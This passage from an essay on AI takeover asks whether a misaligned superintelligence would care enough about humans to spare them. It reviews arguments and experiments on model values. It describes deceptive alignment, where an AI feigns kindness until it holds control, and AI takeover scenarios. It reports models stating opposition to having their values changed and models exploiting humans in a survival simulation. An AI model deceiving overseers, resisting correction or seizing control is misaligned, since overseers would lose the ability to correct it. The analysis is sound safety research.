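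This may be too pessimistic about later steps, since an AI that has half-built its shelters has less to lose by finishing them than it had by starting. Still, an AI that cares by comparison would save humans only through repeated luck, whereas one that cares by share would include humans in the plan it likes best and so have a reason to continue every time it reconsidered.

Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not therefore 95% nice, and can't be counted on to give humanity a respectable portion of its resources. In their view, an AI with some humanlike values is very different from one that has all our values at a low weight and acts on them once it has satisfied its other wants. They write that flourishing people must be part of the AI's "most preferred reachable outcome". This is right, but it doesn't settle which way an AI would care. If an AI cares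 by share, its most preferred reachable outcome is one in which humans have their billionth.

### Minds that would care by share

Diminishing returns can lead an AI to care by share. If its satisfaction rises with the logarithm of what it spends on each goal, it will give every goal a fixed fraction of its wealth. The commenter with the fruit example suspected that Greenblatt was assuming something like this about all of the AI's other desires, but Greenblatt denied it.

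A mind could also divide its resources into shares if it had several drives that bargained with one another. Each drive would have some power to block the rest, so they would have to leave it something. If the mind instead added its drives into a single score, the drive that got the most out of a galaxy would get every galaxy. In a bargain, a weak drive can do well if its goal takes few resources. Suppose a drive to keep humans alive has a claim on a millionth of the mind's resources, or 20,000 galaxies. It could give up nearly all of them in return for a month's delay, which loses a quarter of a galaxy, and the other drives would gain from the trade.

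Such a bargain might not last. Another commenter on the notes observed that today's language models seem to have a range of motives, including kindness. But an AI that reflects on its goals may be under some pressure to make them stable, which could lead it to follow one motive instead of balancing several. The commenter gave roughly even odds that such an AI would end up pursuing its top motive and little else.

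Rules against harming others work differently. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks AIs trained on human culture will likely respect the boundaries of any being that matters morally. An AI with this rule needn't think humans are a good use of matter, and it would see no reason to create them if none existed. It leaves them alone because they are already there, and it would do the same for octopus people. Such an AI rules out killing people as a way to get a galaxy, rather than setting aside a share of its wealth for them, so it spares them even when that means giving up more resources than an AI comparing uses of matter ever would.

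The commenter argued that a superintelligence could keep rules that make it poorer because of the AI that built it. If this earlier AI has messy, humanlike principles and manages to build a successor that shares them, it will not allow the successor to ignore them, even if following them seems to sacrifice some value. The argument depends on the earlier AI succeeding at alignment, which its human developers failed to do. It also requires the earlier AI to object to wiping out humanity, and the commenter admits that if it doesn't, the argument gives us no protection.

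The rule would also have to cover side effects. An AI that refused to kill anyone deliberately might still accept deaths caused by its industry. A rule strict enough to forbid those deaths would probably also forbid seizing power from people against their will. An AI that has taken over either never had a rule that strict or found an exception to it.

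## Whether a misaligned AI would be slightly kind

How an AI would weigh kindness against the resources of whole galaxies matters only if it has some kindness. An AI might end up with some concern for people even if its developers fail to give it the values they intended. That concern could save people only if it lasted while the AI became far more capable and worked out what it wanted.

### How an AI could come to care

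Christiano doubts that anyone can rule out a misaligned AI being slightly kind. In his comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he says that preferences form in a messy way, which is part of why alignment is hard, and he suspects that most minds don't have simple and coherent preferences. Humans created the AI, interacted with it and must have looked like important actors in its world, so it could come to care about them a little in many ways, for better or worse. He knows of no plausible model of AI psychology that would make us confident an AI wouldn't care at all. He could see putting the chance that it would care as low as 50%, "but not 10%".

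This argument rests on our ignorance of how AIs form preferences, and it counts against confident pessimism more than it supports any particular number. The way developers build language models gives a more specific reason for hope. They first train a model to predict enormous amounts of human writing, then reward it for being helpful and for refusing to do harm. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026) argues that a model which learns the patterns in human writing absorbs human values along with human knowledge, because it uses values to determine what is relevant. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, does not apply to language models.

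That goes too far. Human writing is full of cruelty as well as kindness, and a model trained on it can write dialogue for a torturer or a saint. Heylighen is also describing systems that take their goals from a user's prompt and have no drive of their own, which would not be true of an AI that had seized the world. But an AI could be slightly kind even if the orthogonality thesis is true, as long as this way of building a mind tends to produce some concern for people.

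An AI could also pick up a rule of respecting other beings' boundaries, which requires no special fondness for humans. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares this to how humans might treat a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. If one already existed, we probably wouldn't want to let it die out, even though we didn't evolve any feelings about octopus civilisations in particular. We would be applying a general idea of who deserves to be left alone to a case we had never met, and an AI could apply the same idea to us. Its developers would only need to have given it a rule broad enough to include humans, rather than exactly the right feelings about them.

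### Only one example

Humans are the only minds we know of that have both great power over other species and some desire to spare them. From this single case, we can't easily tell whether such a desire is common among powerful minds or peculiar to us.

Human kindness is also a less encouraging precedent than it first appears, because people have often been kind only to their own group. People who were gentle with their own children have owned slaves and massacred their neighbours, and who counts as part of the group has varied greatly with upbringing and politics. An AI could inherit human kindness and extend it only to other AIs. But conquerors and slave owners usually had a great deal to gain from their victims' land and labour, so their behaviour is weak evidence about what they would have done if sparing them had cost only a billionth of their wealth.

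Soares wrote *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) to answer people who expect training to produce kindness much as evolution did. They argue that a mind growing up among other minds benefits from caring about them. They point out that sociopaths have not taken over the human population, apparently because people are good at spotting anyone who wants to make deals but doesn't really care. Soares replies that kindness is only one way to gain others' trust. Our kinder ancestors had more children, presumably because others trusted and allied with them. A mind could win the same trust by building a record of honesty, letting others read its thoughts, or merging with its allies.

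Even minds that adopt some of their partners' goals can differ in how long their patience lasts, which kinds of cheating they notice, and when their tolerance turns into friendship. In humans, these details were shaped by our ancestors' circumstances and the way neurons work. Soares expects them to turn out differently in a very different mind, in ways we wouldn't recognise as nice. For example, power corrupts humans, but a slightly different kind of power might corrupt an AI, and nobody would know to guard against it.

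Empathy may depend on a quirk of the brain. If people understand others with the same machinery they use to understand themselves, that would explain why imagining someone else's pain hurts. An AI's model of humans might have nothing in common with its model of itself, so it could predict our pain perfectly and feel nothing. Soares gives this as one example of how two minds can respond to the same incentives in very different ways.

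These are good reasons to doubt that kindness would evolve again in an alien mind. They apply less to a language model, which does not have to develop kindness from scratch. Its training data contains countless descriptions of patience, cheating and friendship as humans understand them, and its developers reward it for behaving in line with that understanding. But a model can still produce kind behaviour without the motive. It has to learn what a kind person would say in order to predict human writing, and it could use this knowledge to play a part, as an actor does.

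### What reflection might do to kindness

Soares's last argument is that reflection would destroy whatever kindness the AI did acquire. Training is likely to leave an AI with conflicting goals, and a capable AI will notice the conflicts and resolve them. Suppose it is kind when it thinks about particular people but reaches ruthless conclusions when it thinks about game theory in the abstract, as some human game theorists do. It might decide that the theory is right and remove its kindness. Or suppose it is nice only when there is a smiling human in front of its camera. People are similarly inconsistent, since they would rescue a child drowning in front of them but do little for a distant one. Many who notice this conclude that they should do more for the distant child, but an AI might resolve the inconsistency by no longer caring about either.

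A misaligned AI that examined the idea of niceness closely could also separate it into parts, such as pleasing people, avoiding quarrels, doing what others ask and not causing pain. It might keep the parts that suited its other goals and build them into something that it valued as much as niceness but that no longer involved living people.

Reflection can also strengthen a weak motive. Soares himself describes someone who enjoys sneering at the other side but eventually reforms because of a hint of doubt, even though the pleasure was much stronger than the doubt. He uses the example to show that a motive's strength is poor evidence of whether it will survive. If so, even a faint kindness may survive, and the unpredictability of reflection is a reason to be unsure whether an AI's final values will include kindness, rather than sure that they won't.

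Repeated reflection is more worrying, because an AI that redesigns itself many times has many chances to lose a value and might never get it back. If each redesign had a 10% chance of removing kindness, kindness would have only a 12% chance of surviving twenty redesigns. The chance of loss could be far lower, though, because an AI that cares about people even slightly has a reason not to delete that concern.

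*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) provides weak evidence from existing models about how reflection might change an AI's values. When models reasoned step by step instead of answering directly, their values shifted towards what the psychologist Shalom Schwartz calls self-enhancement (power and achievement) and conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Schwartz's scheme places concern for others opposite self-enhancement, so the shift is somewhat discouraging for anyone hoping that reflection would make an AI kinder. But a few paragraphs of reasoning are very different from a mind rebuilding its own goals, and some of the models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, are old.

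Reflection helps explain why Soares thinks that making an AI care a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as alignment itself. The hard part would be giving an AI any chosen value that lasts. Developers who could reliably make an AI devote a billionth of its concern to people could presumably raise that to a half, so aiming for less hardly makes their job easier.

That is convincing if developers have to produce the kindness on purpose. Christiano thinks an AI could pick it up by accident, along with many other things, and developers who can't reliably control an AI's values can't reliably keep kindness out. Soares told Christiano it is "moderately likely" that an AI would care a tiny bit about something kind of like humans. He still expects us to die, because the AI would build its own improved version of the thing it cared about. He and Christiano therefore disagree more about whether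 an AI's faint concern would be for actual humans than about whether it would have any.

### Byrnes's argument for ruthlessness

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn roughly as brains do, is more pessimistic about whether an AI would care about people at all. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), he predicts that by default an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would lie, cheat and steal whenever this benefited it, and would not care whether anyone lived or died.

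Byrnes starts with an AI that can found companies or invent new sciences. Such an AI isn't choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the ones that work. Byrnes thinks there are only two explanations in practice. One is consequentialism, by which he means that the AI wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that will bring them about. The other is imitation, in which the AI predicts what a skilled human would do and does that.

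An AI that searches for whatever achieves its goal will be ruthless unless something stops it. If the goal is to make a person happy, forcibly drugging them may be the most reliable way to achieve it. An AI that learns that lying is bad may avoid only the lies that would get it caught. As evidence, Byrnes cites people who built such systems before language models took over the field and found that their programs exploited any loophole in a goal. Humans also choose actions for their results, but evolution gave them social instincts that restrain them. He argues that nobody yet knows how to give an AI something equivalent.

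AIs that imitate people are different, because most people aren't ruthless. Byrnes attributes nearly all the abilities of language models to imitation and agrees that they aren't sociopaths by default, but he denies that imitation can lead to superintelligence. He thinks either language models will stay imitators and a different kind of AI will overtake them, or someone will make them superintelligent by giving them the full power of consequentialism. He expects ruthless AI in both cases.

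When a commenter challenged this, Byrnes imagined sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He asked what it would take for them to build up new sciences, as humanity did. The models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would pile up, so he thinks the test would have to be whether an idea helped to achieve something. Over the centuries, the results of this selection would gradually replace everything the models had learned by imitating humans.

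The commenter pointed out that human inventors already combine the pursuit of goals with social instincts. A model that imitated people well enough might learn to invent as they do, with the same restraint, and use that ability to keep learning. Byrnes answered that language models can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but not the learning in between. The commenter wasn't optimistic either, and thought developers could probably build models capable of filling the box but would likely make them ruthless by accident.

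Byrnes's argument is strongest for an AI that learns for a very long time without humans. A takeover could come much earlier, while human writing still shaped much of what the AI wanted, and once in control, the AI could choose to preserve those values as it kept learning. A ruthless AI can also have a goal that is about people. The AI that drugs people to make them happy will do anything to reach its goal, but that goal leads it to keep them alive. Whether a ruthless AI gives any weight to humans depends on where its goal came from.

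### A distorted goal or an unrelated one

Suppose developers reward an AI for answers that people find kind and helpful, and it ends up wanting people to look pleased or to keep asking for help. These goals are distorted versions of what the developers intended. The AI is misaligned and may be very dangerous, but its goals still involve people.

Training could also give an AI a goal that has nothing to do with people. The AI might then realise that its developers would train the goal away if they knew about it, and so act kindly until it was in control. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Further training would do little to make the kindness real, because the AI would already be behaving as the developers want.

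Much of the disagreement about slight kindness comes from which of these failures people expect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI with a distorted goal has a 70% chance of keeping some concern for living people, and an AI with an unrelated goal has a 5% chance. Someone who expects 80% of misaligned AIs to have distorted goals should put the overall chance at 57%, while someone who expects 20% should put it at 18%. Two people could therefore agree on the chance for each kind of AI and still reach very different overall estimates.

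The 5% is there because an AI with an unrelated goal might have other goals too. A model that secretly wanted something strange would still have learned from human writing, and could have kept some minor human attachments alongside its main goal.

Competition could gradually eliminate kindness even if the first powerful AIs had it. If many AIs build successors, those best at seizing resources will build the most, and caring about humans doesn't help with that. But when this concern takes up only a billionth of an AI's resources, the disadvantage is tiny. A line of AIs that grew more slowly by one part in a billion per generation would be only 0.1% behind after a million generations. Slight kindness is in more danger from a race in which any delay is a serious disadvantage, or from a careless redesign that removes it, since competition wouldn't restore it.

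### What current models value

Researchers can't examine a superintelligence, but they have measured how language models choose between human lives and other things. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes and had them say which they preferred, answering only "A" or "B". They asked in both orders, to cancel any habit of picking whichever option came first. They then gave each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ, and adjusted these until they matched the choices as closely as possible, using the formula

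chance of choosing A over B = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ turns the difference in value into a probability between 0 and 1. If a model had answered haphazardly, no set of values would have fitted well. The fit improved as models got larger. The largest contradicted themselves, by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in less than 1% of the sets of three that the researchers checked.

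The values were often unpleasant. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, treated one Japanese life as worth about ten American lives and put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More reassuringly, most, but not all, of the larger models were strongly opposed to gaining power by force.

A tenfold bias between nationalities is appalling in a moral adviser, but it makes little difference to whether humans survive. An AI that valued each of us at a tenth of the proper amount would still care far more than necessary if our survival required only a billionth of its total concern. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the value a model put on a quantity often grew logarithmically, so that going from one life to two added as much value as going from a million to two million. An AI that valued everything it wanted in this way would judge gains and losses in proportion to what it already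 had. But the models may simply have picked up the human habit of treating large numbers alike, and they weren't tested on choices about anything as large as a galaxy.

The values also shift with the task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models ranked 50 outcomes when asked directly and when writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall order hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but 61% of outcomes changed rank between at least two settings. For a typical pair of outcomes, the exchange rate differed by a factor of 2.47 between settings. When writing a school essay, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video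 script and for none in the other settings.

A model doesn't put one fixed price on a human life. But its prices usually vary by a factor of two or three, and the argument for survival could hold even if they varied much more. Models consistently prefer saving lives to receiving money, which matters more here than the exact price.

A bigger doubt is whether these preferences move a model to do anything. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, worked out what seven models preferred, then asked them for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. They told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was judged the best. The outcome was usually saving the lives of people of some religion or nationality, or of some kind of animal. Judges who didn't know what was at stake compared the results. Work done for an outcome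 the model ranked highly beat work done for one it ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Offering a favoured outcome also produced no better work than offering nothing.

After a direct appeal for effort, the models wrote versions that won 76.8% of the time, so they could have tried harder. Their work got worse when success would fund something harmful, winning only 40.5% of the time against work with no cause attached. This looks more like reluctance to take part in harm than a wish to do good. Such reluctance could be enough to spare humans, but it may not extend to a new situation, because Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

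Slight kindness may also give way under pressure. Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, placed 11 models in a simulation where they had to find resources to survive and could break the rules by taking some that humans critically needed. Some models behaved ethically, some exploited the humans, and others did either depending on the circumstances. Many behaved worse when resources were scarce. An AI would face similar pressure during a struggle for control, but not after it had won.

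All these results support the claim that models trained with current methods put some positive value on human life, at least in what they choose when asked. They can't show that an AI that took over would value human life. An AI hiding an unrelated goal would also choose to save the lives every time. And a takeover would mean that training had failed badly in at least one system, so the AI in charge is unlikely to be typical of the models in these experiments.

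### How well trained-in values last

Some experiments test how later training affects a value a model already has. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a small model they had trained on 3,000 texts expressing compassion for animals. It scored 60.2% on a test of how it reasons about animals' interests. After further training on 5,000 examples of ordinary helpfulness, it scored 35.7%. A copy trained on programming examples instead scored 65.2%, which was not a significant change from 60.2%.

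Animals are a good stand-in for humans after a takeover because they have no say in the training. The helpfulness training removed much of the model's compassion for them just by rewarding it for attending to something else, without encouraging cruelty. A superintelligence that kept learning, with nobody rewarding it for kindness to people, might lose its kindness in the same way. But the programming result suggests that this depends on what it learns, and the researchers tested only one model, which had eight billion parameters and was small by current standards.

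A larger effort at OpenAI had more encouraging results. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, used 5% of a model's reinforcement learning to reward traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. On 44 of 53 other tests of good behaviour, the model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training. They then tried to make the model misaligned by training it to give bad medical advice. Its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had been through no reinforcement learning at all. The smaller drop might therefore be due to reinforcement learning in general rather than to the 5%, in which case training might entrench bad values as firmly as good ones.

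People chose the later training in both experiments, but an AI in control would choose its own. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, though they measured stated preferences and did not find that the models actually resist. If a superintelligence had the same tendency, it would try to preserve all the values it had when it took over, including any slight kindness.

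## Why the motive must be about what humans want

An AI could stay slightly kind through every redesign and still leave us dead, or alive in a way none of us would choose. This is Yudkowsky and Soares’s main reply to people who hope a weak motive will be enough. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they argue that we will get nothing from an AI unless it cares about us in exactly the right way. A billionth of its resources would be plenty for us, but the AI would spend that billionth on whatever its motive was about.

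### Motives that are about something else

Some people expect a motive unrelated to human welfare to protect humans. xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, plans to make its AI care above all about truth and curiosity, in the hope that it will look after humans because we discover truths and are interesting. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from If Anyone Builds It, applies the same reasoning to symmetry, a less noble-sounding goal. Although humans are symmetrical and manufacture car wheels, which are more so, an AI that loved symmetry could rearrange a person's atoms into something far more symmetrical. Even if its peculiar notion of symmetry ranked humans highest, it would do best to clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the clones using as few resources as possible.

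Farmers have treated chickens in much this way. They want eggs and have no better way to get them, so they keep hens in the miserable conditions that produce the most eggs for the money. They have also bred meat birds with breasts so large that some cannot walk. People press farms to do better because they care about the chickens themselves, and a desire for eggs alone would never have led them to do it.

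Being interesting to the AI would not protect us either. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) suggests that an AI that valued humans as historical relics might preserve our brains in amber or keep a digital record of how our atoms were arranged. It could devote half the universe to preserving such relics without keeping anyone alive.

### A billionth for "free people getting what they want"

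Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would care about people, because they think the human habit of caring a little about every idea we come across is a quirk, perhaps the result of peer pressure and our tribal ancestry. But for the sake of argument, they suppose that the AI does prefer "free people getting what they want" and would devote up to a millionth of the universe to it. They then give examples, not predictions, of what it might do.

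The AI would have to decide who counts as a person. If it counted every animal about equally, it might devote most of its efforts to nematodes, the tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth. Humanity could still survive on an equal share. Assuming there are 50 billion nematodes for every human, humanity as a whole would get about 40 stars if the AI divided a billionth of the reachable universe, or about two trillion stars, equally among individual animals. We would be in more danger if the AI remodelled the Earth for worms without separately considering what humans need.

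The AI would also have to decide which wants to satisfy. It might grant any wish that anyone made, within some budget of energy and matter. Humanity would then last only until somebody wished for its destruction. Even if only one person in a billion would ever do so, the chance that none of eight billion people would is about 1 in 3,000. But this AI would let one person's wish override everyone else's wish to stay alive, which fits poorly with caring about people getting what they want. A more careful AI might separate people so that they couldn't harm one another, then grant each of them limited wishes. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that all but the most cautious and thoughtful people would ruin their minds or their lives. Or the AI might build us a small world and fulfil every desire we now seem to have, including spiteful and vengeful ones we might otherwise have outgrown.

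Even an AI that perfectly understood what we want now would have to deal with the fact that people change. It might govern humanity forever by the values of the 2020s, when AI training began in earnest. An AI that governed by the values of the 1720s would still be enforcing slavery. Or the AI might let us change but push us in a direction it liked, until our descendants became something we would find twisted.

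Finally, the AI could keep people in a form they didn't choose. It might decide that it couldn't spare much matter for humans, scan everyone's brain, and leave the copies to themselves in a simulated world, without protecting them from one another. The first copies to master the workings of that world could then rule the rest until the stars died out.

Yudkowsky and Soares think these cases don't come to mind because we are used to dealing with other humans, who share so many of our values that we rarely have to spell out what we mean. For example, a friend who offers to get you anything you want for your birthday doesn't need to be told that this excludes your neighbour's kidney.

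Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, raises a similar worry in a different way in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2026). He assumes that the stronger party is willing to serve the weaker one, and imagines the memoirs of humans who serve ants. In one memoir, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies to spear them. In another, the humans are allowed to act only in ways that ants could recognise, such as leading an infected ant away from its colony. They understand the fungus that is killing the ants but cannot use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

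The most devoted humans in Conitzer's chapter treat the ant hill as sacred. They fill other planets with laboratories for protecting the ants and plan to move the Earth to safety as the Sun ages, but they never let the ants leave Earth or live in a different kind of hill. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand. It decides that some would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood spaceships would no longer be much like an ant. But the ants in the sacred hill are alive and safer than ever, and the council's difficulty arises only when it tries to give ants more than survival and safety.

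### How other preferences bend a good one

Yudkowsky and Soares's second objection is that the AI would have many other preferences, which could change how it acted on the one about people. This objection would apply even if the AI understood exactly what we meant.

They illustrate this with the human wish to preserve nature. Many people sincerely want to, but few like the mosquitoes that kill children or the larvae that eat living animals. If humanity had enough power over nature, it would probably remove these things, or at least supply an anaesthetic. That would make nature kinder, but it wouldn't preserve nature as it is. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might similarly want to change us. It might find us too noisy, too unhappy or too inclined to argue, and keep a version of humanity it preferred.

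An AI could edit humans even if keeping them alive takes few resources. Keeping an edited human alive takes about as much matter as keeping an unedited one, so once the AI has decided to keep people, a very slight preference about what they are like could determine what it does to them.

How much it edits them depends on what exactly it wants to preserve. Let e be how far the AI changes people, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (beyond recognition). Say that changing them completely would satisfy its other preferences by an amount q and frustrate its wish to preserve humans by an amount p. If it just wants there to be humans, a small change may hardly bother it, so that its loss grows with the square of e:

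net gain = q × e − p × e²

This is greatest when e = q ÷ 2p, so the AI makes some edits however small q is. If q is a tenth of p, the AI changes people a twentieth of the way.

Now suppose the AI objects to changing people without their consent, and minds the first small change as much as any later one:

net gain = q × e − p × e

If q is less than p, any change leaves the AI worse off, so it leaves people as they are. If q is greater than p, it remakes them completely. A rule against unwanted changes could still protect people even though p is small by assumption, because q includes only the preferences that changing people would help satisfy. An AI could have a billion other wants, nearly all about what to build in distant galaxies, and gain nothing from making us quieter.

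### Some of our values, or all of them faintly

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish an AI with only some human values from one with all of them at a low weight. An AI with all our values at a weight of one in a billion would make a good human future in about twenty galaxies and do something else with the rest. An AI with most but not all of our values might devote every galaxy to something no human would want.

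Their example is an AI that shares every human value except the taste for novelty, so it finds the best possible day and repeats it forever. They don't consider this a plausible outcome, because engineers good enough to get everything else right could surely stop the AI before they had finished. The example shows how much can depend on one omission. If a good life were the sum of twenty equal ingredients, an AI that got nineteen right would give us 95% of it. If it is more like a product, one ingredient at zero makes the whole thing zero.

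An AI might not need a complete list of ingredients, though. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers might one day give it a goal that refers to humans and to whatever they are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser and knew more. The AI would then learn the details from us, so nobody would have to write down that people get bored. This would be easier than solving all of ethics. They still think it is far beyond current methods, because the AI would need the right notions of "humanity" and of what humans are trying to do, and would have to let people correct its mistakes.

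### Respecting what others want

In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt describes a kind of caring "where you respect the actual preferences of existing intelligent agents" (preference-respecting care). He thinks an AI is reasonably likely to acquire a small amount of it by default, even if developers put only as much effort into alignment as their business requires.

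One commenter called this a very narrow target among all possible minds and argued that if there were a decent chance of hitting it, the alignment problem would be 90% solved. Greenblatt replied that humans put some weight on other beings' preferences even though the target is just as narrow for us. The commenter pointed out that this is again an argument from a single example. But another participant noticed that the objection is also flawed, because we can't tell from a list of possible minds how likely each one is. Developers don't pick minds at random, and by training on human writing they at least aim toward the target.

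An AI that has taken over has overridden what humans wanted on a huge scale, so any respect it has for our preferences must be weak. But it may still have some, and that could be enough for it to spare us, because seizing power gained it nearly the whole reachable universe, while killing us afterwards would gain it perhaps a billionth more.

In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why a motive like this could save people without including most human values. Clippy is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Carlsmith points out that a utilitarian who wanted only the greatest possible amount of pleasure would, with enough power, also kill everyone, because human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure. Such a mind would be just as deadly as the paperclip maximiser, even though its ideas about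 what is good would be recognisably human. Carlsmith sees niceness as a direct response to what others want. If some aliens don't want to be killed, that in itself is a reason not to kill them, whether or not anyone likes what they do with their planet.

He asks us to imagine a group of people in an ordinary liberal society who love paperclips. They are kind and obey the law, but they spend their money on boxes of paperclips and stack them in their garages. Their neighbours may think this is a sad waste and still leave them alone. The neighbours only have to recognise that what goes on in someone else's garage is mostly not their business, which doesn't require a theory of what would be good for paperclip lovers. An AI could likewise think that human lives were a waste of carbon and still leave us alone.

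This deals with several of the cases in the supplement. An AI that left us alone wouldn't have to choose between our impulsive wants and our considered ones, or decide which decade's values to enforce. And if it did try to read our preferences, nearly every way of reading them would include not being killed. It would find this in what people say, what they do, what they would want on reflection and what most of them believed in the 2020s. Even people who want revenge generally hope to be around to enjoy it. (Some people do want to die, but an AI that respected their wishes would have no reason to kill everyone else.)

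However, Carlsmith is describing human ethics at its best and doesn't predict that an AI will share it. He also doesn't claim that its structure is natural enough for many kinds of agents to arrive at it. He quotes Yudkowsky's view that niceness is specific to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and concedes that this may be right.

### The aliens who want to be paperclips

Greenblatt asked his critics to suppose that humans stayed in control of the future and met some weaker aliens who wanted to go on living on their planet instead of being replaced with computronium, which is matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. He asked whether humans would do anything to them that the aliens would consider as bad as being killed.

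A commenter answered with a harder case. Imagine a planet of conscious beings who have not yet built a superintelligence. They have various desires, and their children, if you took them and raised them with care, would grow up to enjoy themselves in some alien way. But under the planet's conventional morality, the best possible future is to build a superintelligent paperclip maximiser and let it turn everyone, including the children, into paperclips. The aliens would strongly object to anyone diverting them from this. Making lots of paperclips somewhere else wouldn't satisfy them, just as a utopia in another galaxy wouldn't persuade humanity to accept being turned into paperclips.

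The commenter wasn't sure what humanity would do, but predicted that a significant faction would demand violent intervention. They concluded that humans don't respect other agents' preferences in a way that is safe for weaker agents.

The humans who demanded the intervention would mainly want to stop the aliens from killing themselves and their children, even though this would override the aliens' deepest wish. The example works because these aliens cannot both stay alive and get what they want, as nearly all humans can. An AI that treated us as these humans would treat the aliens might overrule us on many things, but it would not be trying to kill us.

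The children on the commenter's planet matter too, because far fewer humans would want to invade if only consenting adults became paperclips. Carlsmith thinks even someone who greatly preferred joy to paperclips would be right to leave a peaceful civilisation of paperclip makers mostly alone. But he allows intervention to prevent harm to others, as when a parent tortures a child behind drawn blinds. He recalls a Yudkowsky story in which humans discover aliens who eat their own conscious, suffering children. The humans decide to intervene by force, but look for ways to save the children while preserving as much of the aliens' culture as they can.

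The example still weakens Greenblatt's case somewhat. He had asked about treatment as bad as death from the aliens' point of view, and these aliens might well consider a rescue that bad. Humans could be in their position if we want something that an AI finds as appalling as we find the mass suicide. Factory farming is an obvious candidate. In an interview that Carlsmith describes, Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens whose society had an equivalent of factory farming. Yudkowsky accepted that Fridman was nice and wouldn't simply slaughter the aliens on his way out. An AI with similar scruples might shut down our farms and leave the farmers alive. But it could also be appalled by something more basic to human life, such as our bodies' aging and pain, and insist on curing us.

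Other commenters were less confident that humans would treat even ordinary aliens well. One thought humans would care about the aliens' preferences but might upload them anyway, because the same amount of matter could then support many more aliens or humans. If the aliens regarded uploading as death, humans would be treating them in the way Greenblatt had hoped they would avoid, and doing so for efficiency rather than to rescue children. The same commenter would favour getting rid of a vulnerable paperclip maximiser found at the far edge of the galaxy.

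### A good future and staying alive

Carlsmith separates the fear that AIs will kill everyone from the fear that their values, and not ours, will determine what becomes of the universe. People often treat these as one fear. Yudkowsky and Soares care about both outcomes. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, from If Anyone Builds It, they call wiping out humanity "a grotesque tragedy in its own right", and elsewhere they say that confining humanity to a terrarium would waste a universe that we could have filled with love and laughter.

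Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about narrow targets is much stronger as a reason for the second fear. They conclude that very few kinds of slight caring "lead to a wonderful future". That may well be true, but Greenblatt is estimating how many people die, and a weak motive could keep eight billion people alive without producing anything wonderful. The table applies both standards to Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, counting unwanted uploading and drastic changes without consent as deaths, as Greenblatt does.

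| What the AI does with its small share | Do people living now survive? | Would they call it a good future? |
|---|---|---|
| Grants any wish, with no safeguards | Not for long | No |
| Separates people and grants limited wishes | Mostly, though many ruin their minds | Only a careful few |
| Satisfies every present want, including revenge | Many do | No |
| Enforces the values of the 2020s for ever | Yes | Less and less |
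| Steers how humanity changes | Yes, if the changes are slow | Not if they saw where it led |
| Builds a paradise for nematodes | Only if it also provides for humans | Doubtful |
| Uploads everyone without asking | Only those who would accept it on reflection | Not under a permanent dictator |
| Edits people to suit its other preferences | Not if the edits go far | No |

None of these futures is good, but people survive in a fair number of them. Yudkowsky and Soares chose the cases to show how caring can go wrong, so the proportion can't be used as a probability of survival.

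People sometimes conflate the two standards. The essay *Varieties of Doom* complains that people fear many different outcomes as strongly as they fear death, although some are less bad than death and some are worse. John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, also groups different outcomes together, giving a single probability for outright extinction and a future in which a tiny fraction of humanity lives on in a zoo. That makes sense for someone who cares chiefly about whether humanity has a future worth having, or about the billions who would die in either case, but the difference would matter a good deal to the people in the zoo.

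The supplement's argument is a reason to doubt that we would survive if the AI wants there to be humans but doesn't care what the existing ones want. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes observed that such an AI might be content with a fake that takes fewer resources, as a child who wants a pet may settle for a plush toy. It could also replace us with people who were easier to look after, or store everyone as software and never run it. Greenblatt counts permanently paused uploads as dead, though he expects an AI with any motive to run them, because this would take so few of its resources. An AI with preference-respecting care couldn't substitute anything for us, because a copy or a replacement wouldn't satisfy a person who wants to go on living.

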